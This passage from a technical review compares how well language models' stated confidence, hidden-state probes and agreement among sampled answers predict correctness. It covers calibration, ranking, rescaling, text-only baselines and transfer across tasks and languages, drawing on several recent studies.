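| MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.638 | 0.864 |
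| MMLU | 0.84 | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.729 | 0.857 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.697 | 0.828 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.27 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| SimpleQA | 0.07 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

The ECE of stated confidence rises steadily as accuracy falls. Nearly all of this calibration error is overconfidence, so adding accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of the model's average stated confidence, which is about 0.99 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on SimpleQA. Confidence therefore fell by about 0.26 from the easiest set to the hardest, while accuracy fell by 0.88.

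Some of this is easy to fix. Xi and colleagues rescaled stated confidence with isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to turn scores into probabilities without reversing their order. On TriviaQA, where they fitted the rescaling, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly lower than the probe's, and AUROC stayed at 0.825. On the three factual sets they hadn't used for fitting, ECE averaged 0.274, so the rescaling would need new labels for each kind of question.

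The Brier decomposition shows a similar pattern. On TriviaQA, resolution is 0.059 for Qwen's stated confidence and 0.116 for the probe, so the probe separates right from wrong answers much better, and it is also well calibrated. On SimpleQA, the resolutions are 0.001 and 0.004. The probe's Brier score there is 0.076, far better than that of stated confidence, mostly because the probe gave every answer a low score. Always reporting the average accuracy would give a better score of 0.062.

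Qwen often left out its confidence on Natural Questions, so Xi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 690 questions where each method had scored at least half of the answers. The gap remained, with ECEs of 0.423 for stated confidence and 0.067 for a probe with the same settings, so missing scores don't explain it.

A second study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found almost no difference in ranking between the probe and stated confidence. It tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict world events. The model read news articles, reasoned, and gave an answer with a probability. On 3,020 forecasts, both signals had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated probabilities were roughly right below 0.5 and too high above it. When the model reported 0.93, it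 was right 70% of the time, and when it reported 0.75, it was right 44% of the time.

The researchers got the lower ECE with a covariance probe, which uses how hidden-state values vary together across the reasoning trace. Probes that weighted tokens by attention ranked forecasts about as well but were persistently overconfident, so training a classifier on hidden states doesn't guarantee good calibration.

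The researchers also tested two GLM models that had no special training for forecasting. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the values were 0.102 and 0.255. The probes also had higher AUROCs, by 0.099 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.092 for GLM-4.5-Air. Some reasoning traces mentioned the answer or a probability early, which could give a probe an unfair advantage. When the researchers removed these traces, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero.

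The probes' labelled training answers probably account for a fair amount of their lead in ECE, but separate control experiments are needed to measure how much of their overall lead comes from those labels. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), rescaling all the signals with labels made the signals from the model's output much more competitive on ECE, and the linear probe kept only a narrow lead in Brier score (0.184, compared with 0.187 for the next best signal).

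### The best ECE with the worst sorting

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among sampled answers on the same questions. The study used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six question sets, three on factual recall and three on maths. For each combination of model and set, the researchers took 500 questions, kept 100 of them for testing, and sampled ten answers to each question. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations, and the models got 28% of these right.

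Their probe differs from the one Xi and colleagues trained in two important ways. It used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so it couldn't take the answer into account. It was also trained to predict disagreement among the ten answers rather than correctness, using labels that recorded whether their semantic entropy was above or below the median for that model and question set. The researchers then rescaled the signals to predict correctness, separately for each combination of model and question set.

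| Signal | ECE, ten bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe for disagreement | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

(The last row is a calculation from the 28% accuracy, added for scale.)

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three signals but the worst Brier score. Agreement is about 0.006 worse than stated confidence in reliability but 0.032 better in resolution, so its Brier score is much better. Stated confidence has a low ECE because its rescaled values never went above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations, and so stayed fairly close to the average accuracy, much like the constant in the last row.

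Even 0.032 probably overstates how informative stated confidence is. The researchers rescaled the signals separately for each combination of model and question set, so every rescaled signal includes some information about the model's average accuracy on that set. A score that reported only this average would have some resolution when pooled across the ten combinations. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.086 before rescaling and 0.83 afterwards, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between combinations. All three signals gain the same information from rescaling, so their order is more reliable than the size of any one value.

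Some of what the early-layer probes detected may have been the topic or wording of the question. At the first layer where the probe became informative, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question predicted disagreement at least as well in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 on factual recall. This weakens the study's finding that such probes become informative earlier for recall (at about 7% of the model's depth on average) than for maths (about 28%).

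The MATH-500 row in the earlier table is another case where stated confidence has good ECE but ranks answers poorly. Qwen got 94% of those answers right and nearly always reported confidence in the nineties, so it was well calibrated. The Brier score for stated confidence was 0.052, almost the same as the 0.053 Qwen would get by reporting 94.4% every time. The probe ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its Brier score was 0.236 because it was trained on trivia questions, where accuracy was 73%, and its scores were far too low for the maths questions. Rescaling with labelled maths answers could correct the probe's scores, but it could not fix the weak ranking of stated confidence.

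*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a similar but less extreme result, also in maths. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a method meant to improve both its answers and its stated confidence, then tested it on 580 attempts at competition problems. Rescaled stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the next-best signal, which was based on token log-probabilities.

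### Agreement and stated confidence

In the Ghosh study, agreement separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, and each model gave an answer and a confidence in one reply. The researchers sampled three more answers and counted how many matched the first. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959. The study did not test a probe.

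The weakness is the small number of errors. After the researchers dropped one disputed question, nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet remained. Each DeepSeek error accounts for a ninth of the model's AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11.

Agreement fell short of a perfect AUROC for DeepSeek almost entirely because the model repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three extra samples. Those four errors had the highest possible agreement score, so no correct answer could rank above them, and each could count for at most half credit. This limited the AUROC to (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.778, and the actual value was 0.765. For Sonnet, two such errors limited it to 0.875.

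Grading errors also matter in a study this small. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found seven that were right, which raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%. Without the correction, those answers would have looked like confident mistakes. But the researchers describe no similar check of answers marked right, so any wrong answer among them would still count as correct. The calibration results, such as an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek's stated confidence, are even less precise. When Xi and colleagues drew samples of 500 from their 10,000 TriviaQA answers, the probe's ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053, compared with 0.015 on the full set.

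A larger test on the same dataset, TriviaQA, had the opposite result. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, and measured agreement by how similar in meaning its five sampled answers were. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.793 and stated confidence 0.700, but they used 500 questions for agreement and 994 for stated confidence, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable. Token log-probability scored higher than both, at 0.841.

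The agreement scores in these two studies are nearly the same, at 0.77 to 0.79, but stated confidence scored 0.70 for the small model and about 0.95 for DeepSeek and Sonnet. The larger commercial models seem to be much better at stating their confidence, at least on trivia, although the prompts and the answers also differed.

Xi and colleagues also compared all three signals, but only among different answers to the same question. For Qwen, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for the probe, 0.637 for an answer's frequency among the samples, and 0.596 for stated confidence. For Ministral, frequency came first at 0.669, followed by the probe at 0.637 and stated confidence at 0.544. The probe loses most of its advantage in this within-question comparison, which is why it picks answers only about as well as majority voting does.

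On 579 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the probe's average score for the question and the answer frequency were close to each other and to the model's accuracy. On another 134, the probe's score was much higher than the frequency and much closer to the model's accuracy. Accuracy on these questions was 0.77, while the probe's score averaged 0.84 and frequency averaged 0.39.

That last value is suspiciously low. Suppose a fraction a of a question's samples is correct, and the count treats all the correct samples as one answer. Then the average frequency for that question is at least a², because a sample is correct with probability a and, if correct, shares its answer with a fraction a of the samples. With an average accuracy of 0.77, frequency should average at least 0.59. The count almost certainly split correct answers with different wordings into separate groups. Some of the probe's advantage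 on these questions would then disappear if the researchers grouped answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

### The results side by side

The table below covers the comparisons that report separate numbers for at least two of the three signals.

| Study and model | Questions | Measure | Stated confidence | Probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.825 | 0.948 | – |
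| | TriviaQA | ECE | 0.178 | 0.015 | – |
| | SimpleQA | ECE | 0.661 | 0.075 | – |
| | Four factual sets | Within-question AUROC | 0.596 | 0.650 | 0.637 |
| Xi and colleagues, Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.669 | 0.919 | – |
| | Four factual sets | Within-question AUROC | 0.544 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | World events | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
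| | World events | ECE | 0.093 | 0.044 | – |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models | Facts and maths | Resolution | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| | Facts and maths | Brier score | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash | TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.956 | – | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.937 | – | 0.790 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.700 | – | 0.793 |

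No row compares agreement with a probe trained on correctness and tested across questions, the comparison a reader would most want. The Ghosh study comes closest, but its probe was trained to predict something other than correctness.

### How researchers ask for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence is stable enough to count as one signal. They asked for it in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. Formats that measure the same thing should rank questions in a similar order, so the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between labels and the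 choice to answer.

The third format allows a comparison between a model's stated confidence and its decision to answer or pass. With a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average, and passing makes sense only when that chance is below two-thirds. But the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

The correlations are low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, so they gave little information about order. Such high numbers seem to be common in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. On the same items, stated confidence predicted errors at close to chance, while linear probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

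Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when six models were asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they put 78% to 92% of their ratings on three values. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 tracked correctness a little better, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. The models still favored round numbers when given irregular ranges.

Stated confidence seems to be steadier in larger models. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the question about its probability of being correct. In one version, they asked for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one. Scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Someone who sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer would therefore send a somewhat different set each time. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found stated confidence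 fairly stable when the wording or scale of the prompt changed, but less so for models with up to 32 billion parameters, especially when they had to choose among verbal labels. The models in the Ghosh study had at most 7 billion parameters, and two of its three formats didn't use numbers, which may explain why its correlations were much lower.

The prompt used to compute a baseline can change how the baseline compares with stated confidence, even if stated confidence stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed this for token probabilities, using five open models and four datasets. The study held each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the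 answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.

In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better signal switched between stated confidence and token probability, with statistical support in both directions. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Chat models often reply in full sentences, which may explain why a short answer directly after a plain question has a low probability regardless of what the model knows. Consistent with this explanation, adding an instruction to give only a short answer closed most of the gap. Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities therefore need to report the exact text that preceded the answer.

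### Samples, probe targets and tasks

Agreement depends on how many samples researchers draw. With three samples, it has only four possible values, and the highest is easy to reach. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, three more samples will all match it with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, while ten will all match it with probability 0.11. Some of the unanimous errors in the Meyer study might therefore have shown some disagreement with ten samples, though errors that the model repeats every time would not.

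Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, raising the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6 lowered the share of answers in the most common group from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. If agreement is treated as the probability of being right, the same model looks heavily overconfident at 0.2 and slightly underconfident at about 1.6. The ECE of agreement therefore depends partly on the temperature, and it is a poor measure of calibration unless agreement is rescaled first.

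The probe in the Ghosh study came second to agreement largely because it was trained to predict disagreement, so it had to estimate from the question alone what ten samples measure directly. Such a probe could do better than agreement if its smooth predictions were less noisy than ten samples, but this is unlikely. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on correctness labels, using a hidden state from just before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. Because the two probes differed in these ways, the better results of the Xi probe are not evidence against agreement, and we can't conclude from the Ghosh probe's weaker results that probes trained on correctness would also do poorly.

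The probe and stated confidence may compare differently across tasks because the errors have different causes. In the forecasting study, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer and about 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't, so a score could get a respectable AUROC just by tracking whether the articles contained a clear answer. The probe and the stated probability may both mostly do that, which would explain why they ranked forecasts equally well. On factual questions without articles, the model has to answer from memory, and in the Xi study the probe detected gaps in that memory much better than stated confidence did.

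## Control experiments on where the probe's lead comes from

In most of the comparisons above, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on graded answers and the other signals usually weren't. If the probe predicts errors better, it may be using information that never reaches the model's output. But it may also have learned from the graded answers how often this model is wrong, and on which kinds of questions. In that case, the comparison measures the value of graded answers more than the value of hidden states.

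The labels could help by showing how often a model is right, which is enough to correct its overconfidence and so lower ECE. They could also show which topics the model gets wrong, which helps with ranking as well. A classifier could learn those topics from the wording of the questions, without any access to the model.

### Labels for every signal

An obvious test is to give the other signals labels too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, researchers did this with six ways of scoring the answers of Qwen3.5-9B. Two were probes on the hidden state at the last answer token, in the middle layer: a linear probe and a small neural network. The other four used only the model's output. They were stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, the entropy of those answers, and a score the paper calls computed confidence. The researchers rescaled all six by Platt scaling, which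 turns a score c into

σ(a · logit(c) + b), where logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c))

and uses labelled answers to choose a and b.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
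| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

After rescaling, the linear probe has the worst ECE of the six, and its Brier lead over stated confidence falls from 0.037 to 0.014, so the missing labels accounted for roughly 60% of that lead. Its remaining lead over computed confidence, 0.003, is too small to mean much. (Entropy looks terrible before rescaling probably because it runs the wrong way, with high values when the model is unsure. A negative a fixes that.)

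Even the low ECEs in the third column make calibration look better than it is within single datasets. For three commercial models, the researchers fitted one rescaling to several datasets at once, which reduced the ECE of the output-based signals to 0.04–0.09 on the pooled answers but left it at 0.14–0.18 within single datasets. One rescaling can leave confidence too high on one dataset and too low on another, and these errors partly cancel when the answers are pooled.

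The same paper tests ranking with a confidence estimator trained on 348 graded answers by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, so training changes the hidden states themselves. Averaged within datasets, the estimator's AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.698 for agreement among five samples, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.031 to 0.091. The estimator therefore had no clear overall lead over sample agreement, even with labels and access to the model's internals.

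### Rescaling leaves the order alone

Platt scaling with a positive a is an increasing function, so it preserves the order of the scores, including ties, and can't change AUROC. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, 95% becomes 62% and 90% becomes 52%, but every answer that had 95% still ranks above every answer that had 90%. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring values into new ties but can't reverse their order. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task, so rescaling never changed the order of the stated confidences.

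In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.568 to 0.008. Temperature scaling, which divides logit(c) by one fitted number and has no b, only reduced it to 0.302. It can pull a score of 90% towards 50% but never below, which isn't enough for a model that is wrong most of the time. This may help explain why *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods but generally stayed poorly calibrated after temperature scaling.

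A low ECE after rescaling is weak evidence that a score is informative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of models that describe other models' hidden states, reports ECEs close to zero after rescaling even for the least informative scores, because the rescaling learns from labels.

Rescaling with the labels can alone explain most of a probe's lead in ECE, but none of its lead in AUROC. Xi and colleagues' probe ranked TriviaQA answers better than stated confidence did, so that advantage must have come from the hidden states or from what the probe learned about the questions from the labels.

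### What a classifier can learn from the text

To separate these two explanations, researchers train another classifier on the text alone, with the same labels. Ghosh and colleagues did this for their early-layer probes, and the classifier that used only the words of the question often did as well as the probes.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared a probe with an unusually strong text baseline. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question. The text classifiers used the question's words, or features such as its length and any year it mentions, and the one given the most information also had the question's topic and a label for its expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the variation between test folds. On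 the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe beat the best text classifier by 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. To check whether the probe was merely detecting refusals, Kazei dropped them from the evaluation, and about 83% of the lead remained. A larger Qwen model showed no similar lead, so size doesn't seem to be the reason. Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including Llama's, which is a weakness of the experiment. Still, a gap this large means that a text baseline's good performance on one model doesn't show that it will perform well on another.

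Results from other studies are closer to the Qwen result. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports AUROCs on reasoning traces of 0.81 for the probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a text baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states added about 0.05 to a baseline that used question features and token log-probabilities.

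Researchers can also remove a cue from the hidden states instead of giving it to a competing predictor. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would be correct. The researchers therefore used a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what was left. This removes only the linear effect of length, so the probe's accuracy may still reflect nonlinear effects of length or other cues.

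Kapoor and colleagues tried a more general substitute for hidden states. They trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarize a text's meaning. On open-ended questions from MMLU, these classifiers did about as well as a probe on the frozen hidden states of LLaMA-2 7B or Mistral 7B.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much a LoRA estimator depends on the answer. They kept the original correctness labels but replaced each answer in the training data with an incorrect one, so the estimator could learn only which questions go with errors. This estimator matched the ordinary probe and did much worse than one trained on the real answers. They compare learning from questions alone to keeping a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each language, which lets someone predict errors by recognizing the language without understanding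 it. Their probe may have learned little more than which questions go with errors, but it was a classifier on the last layer, which is rarely the best layer in other studies.

### Another model's hidden states

If a probe only detects how hard a question is, another model's hidden states should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a model's hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then made the same prediction from another model's hidden state at the same place. On the full test sets, the other model's states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on maths.

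However, the models matched in whether they were right or wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so a hidden state that reflects Gemma's chance of success is also a good guide to Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now did better in all nine comparisons on facts, by about 5%, but still had no advantage on maths.

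That test somewhat favours the inside probe. On these questions the other model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so any information in its hidden states about its own success pushes the outside probe's prediction the wrong way. Some of the 5% may reflect this penalty rather than an advantage of the inside probe. But the penalty would be unlikely to arise unless hidden states carry information about one particular model's success, which is what the researchers were looking for. The maths result may also depend on timing, since the probe reads the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model has done any working that could go wrong.

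### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran the most thorough set of controls in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. The 600 problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Every problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as a negation.

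The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states, trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the thirtieth, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. Because the model always answered YES, it was wrong exactly when the conclusion was invalid, so the probe also predicted its errors.

Villuri and colleagues then tested two other explanations for the result. To check whether a flexible classifier could reach such a score by fitting noise, they shuffled the labels within each structure and retrained. At most one shuffle in a thousand reached that score. Shuffling can't rule out surface cues, because it also breaks the link between those cues and the labels, so they used text baselines to test for them. The overlap in words between conclusion and premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder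 gave 0.642.

They also trained probes on hidden states from inputs with missing or wrong premises. Without the premises, the input doesn't show whether the conclusion follows, yet the AUROC was still 0.817. With another problem's premises, it was 0.828. So a lot of the signal comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds by itself. This was especially true of negated conclusions, where the probe without premises reached 0.933. That probe scored only 0.592 when the false conclusion swapped the subject and object, as in "the module builds the application" for "the application builds the module", while the probe with the right premises scored 0.915. At least on those items, the hidden states reflect a comparison with the premises.

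The last control uses no probe. It uses the model's margin, which is the score the model gives YES just before it answers minus the score it gives NO. The margin was positive on every trial, so the model always said YES, but the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer switches to NO. Replacing zero with a single threshold fitted on the other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin did equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also brought accuracy to 81%, mostly by shifting the margins to centre on zero.

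| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| AUROC of the YES–NO margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

(The 8B model's written answers did worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.)

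In this setting, most of what the probe detects is already in the output scores, which are available to anyone with access to token probabilities. The probe adds 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the other two. This small addition still has some value, since on the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures recovered the right verdict 63% of the time.

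The probe keeps a larger share of its lead in the same comparison on a spatial task. The model had to say whether a series of moves on a grid ends at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another series, so the position alone did not reveal the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On longer paths, they scored 0.54 and 0.58. The low scores on longer paths are reassuring because they show that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere.

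The probe's lead over the output scores is also larger on open questions. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the probe at the last answer token beat the lowest score among the answer's tokens by 0.10 AUROC on trivia and 0.21 on maths with Mistral, and by 0.04 and 0.06 with Llama. This probe had thousands of training labels and the token score had none, so part of the difference could still come from the probe having learned which questions are hard.

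### When the answer gives itself away

Villuri and colleagues turned to YES-or-NO questions because their probes had not beaten a simple classifier at predicting whether models' written conclusions were correct. The classifier used ten features of the answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. With labels based on keyword matching, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 when transferred to new problems, and the probes had 0.856. When two language models graded the answers instead, the classifier beat the 4B model's probes by about 0.13.

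The models mostly failed by writing fragments or unfinished conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text without examining hidden states. Keyword labels also favored longer answers, which tend to contain more of the expected keywords, so anything that encodes length will appear to predict correctness. Better grading lowered the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

This is a serious concern for studies that use long answers or grade by keywords. It matters less for short factual answers, where a right answer and a wrong one, such as "Hartford" and "New Haven", have much the same form.

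### Transfer to other tasks and formats

Transfer between datasets is a further control, because a probe that has learned the quirks of one dataset should fail on others. As the layer sweeps showed, the probes of Orgad and colleagues rarely beat the token scores on unfamiliar datasets, except between tasks that both rely on recalled facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set about film roles) or both need common sense. Transfer from TriviaQA to maths was an odd exception, and it worked better than transfer from maths to TriviaQA.

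Their scoring was also lenient. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still informative. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks share a direction in the hidden states, but someone who applied such a probe to a new task without labels would trust the wrong answers.

Kapoor and colleagues changed only the question format, training on multiple-choice MMLU questions and testing on the same kind of question without the options. The probe on frozen hidden states transferred poorly, but a LoRA estimator with a suitable prompt transferred well enough to beat a probe trained directly on the open-ended format. Adapting the weights can create features that weren't easy to extract before, so the LoRA estimator's success is weak evidence about the original hidden states. The probe's failure may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Xi and colleagues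 found that transfer gets worse towards the output layers, and Kapoor and colleagues used the last layer.

Probes transfer better within factual recall. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that question-only probes trained on trivia predicted success on a range of other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports reasonable transfer within a domain but not consistently outside it. Even within factual recall, transfer varies by model. In Kazei's study, Llama's probe kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome when moved between three factual datasets, while transfer collapsed for the Qwen and Gemma probes.

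Stated confidence isn't fitted to a dataset, so it doesn't need to transfer in this sense, but its quality also varies with the questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, its AUROC for ranking forecasts was only 0.587 on questions from one unfamiliar news source. The probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on both unfamiliar sources.

### Transfer to other languages

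Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's French answers and applied it unchanged to answers in five other languages. The probe's input is a weighted average of all the layers. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of everyday factual questions translated into many languages.

| Test language | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on the test language | Stated confidence | Token log-probability |
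|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The French probe does almost as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained on those languages. A probe that relied on French words could not do this, especially in Cyrillic script. The drops in English and Polish fall between these and the drop in Japanese, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.73, which are 0.08 and 0.09 below those of probes trained on those languages. Noisy labels can't be the main reason for the drop in Japanese, although grading was less reliable there, because a probe trained in Japanese reached 0.87 with labels from the same grader. On the other question set, a version of MMLU, the French probe had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 in all five languages, about the same as stated confidence where the two can be compared.

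On MKQA, the probe's ECEs are 0.16 to 0.20 for the three languages in the table, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 for stated confidence, but the supervision objection fully applies to this comparison. Qwen got 18% of the French questions right, and between 12% and 18% in these three languages. Using only the French labels, one could have reported 18% confidence for every answer and had an ECE of about 0.06 at worst, which is better than the probe's.

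Kyriakou and colleagues kept the task and changed only the language, so these results don't conflict with those of Orgad and colleagues, who changed the task. A question about an obscure river is hard in Spanish for much the same reason as in French, so a probe could pass this test by detecting either obscurity or whether the model has recalled the fact.

### What "the model knows" can mean

The probe's lead in calibration mostly disappears under these controls, at least when labels from the same task are available for every signal. Its lead in ranking is more robust, but the size depends heavily on what the probe is compared with. The lead is often only a few points over a text classifier or the output scores, and it is clearest on factual recall. Probes also lose most of their advantage among answers to the same question, so much of the remaining lead probably reflects how hard each question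 is for the model.

This bears on the common claim in this literature that a model knows more than it says. Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing something at a given layer to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden states there. The definition is clear and easy to test but very permissive. By the same standard, a sentence-embedding model "knows" when LLaMA-2 will be wrong. It seems more natural to say that the embedding describes the question, and that the classifier learns from the labels which kinds of questions LLaMA-2 gets wrong.

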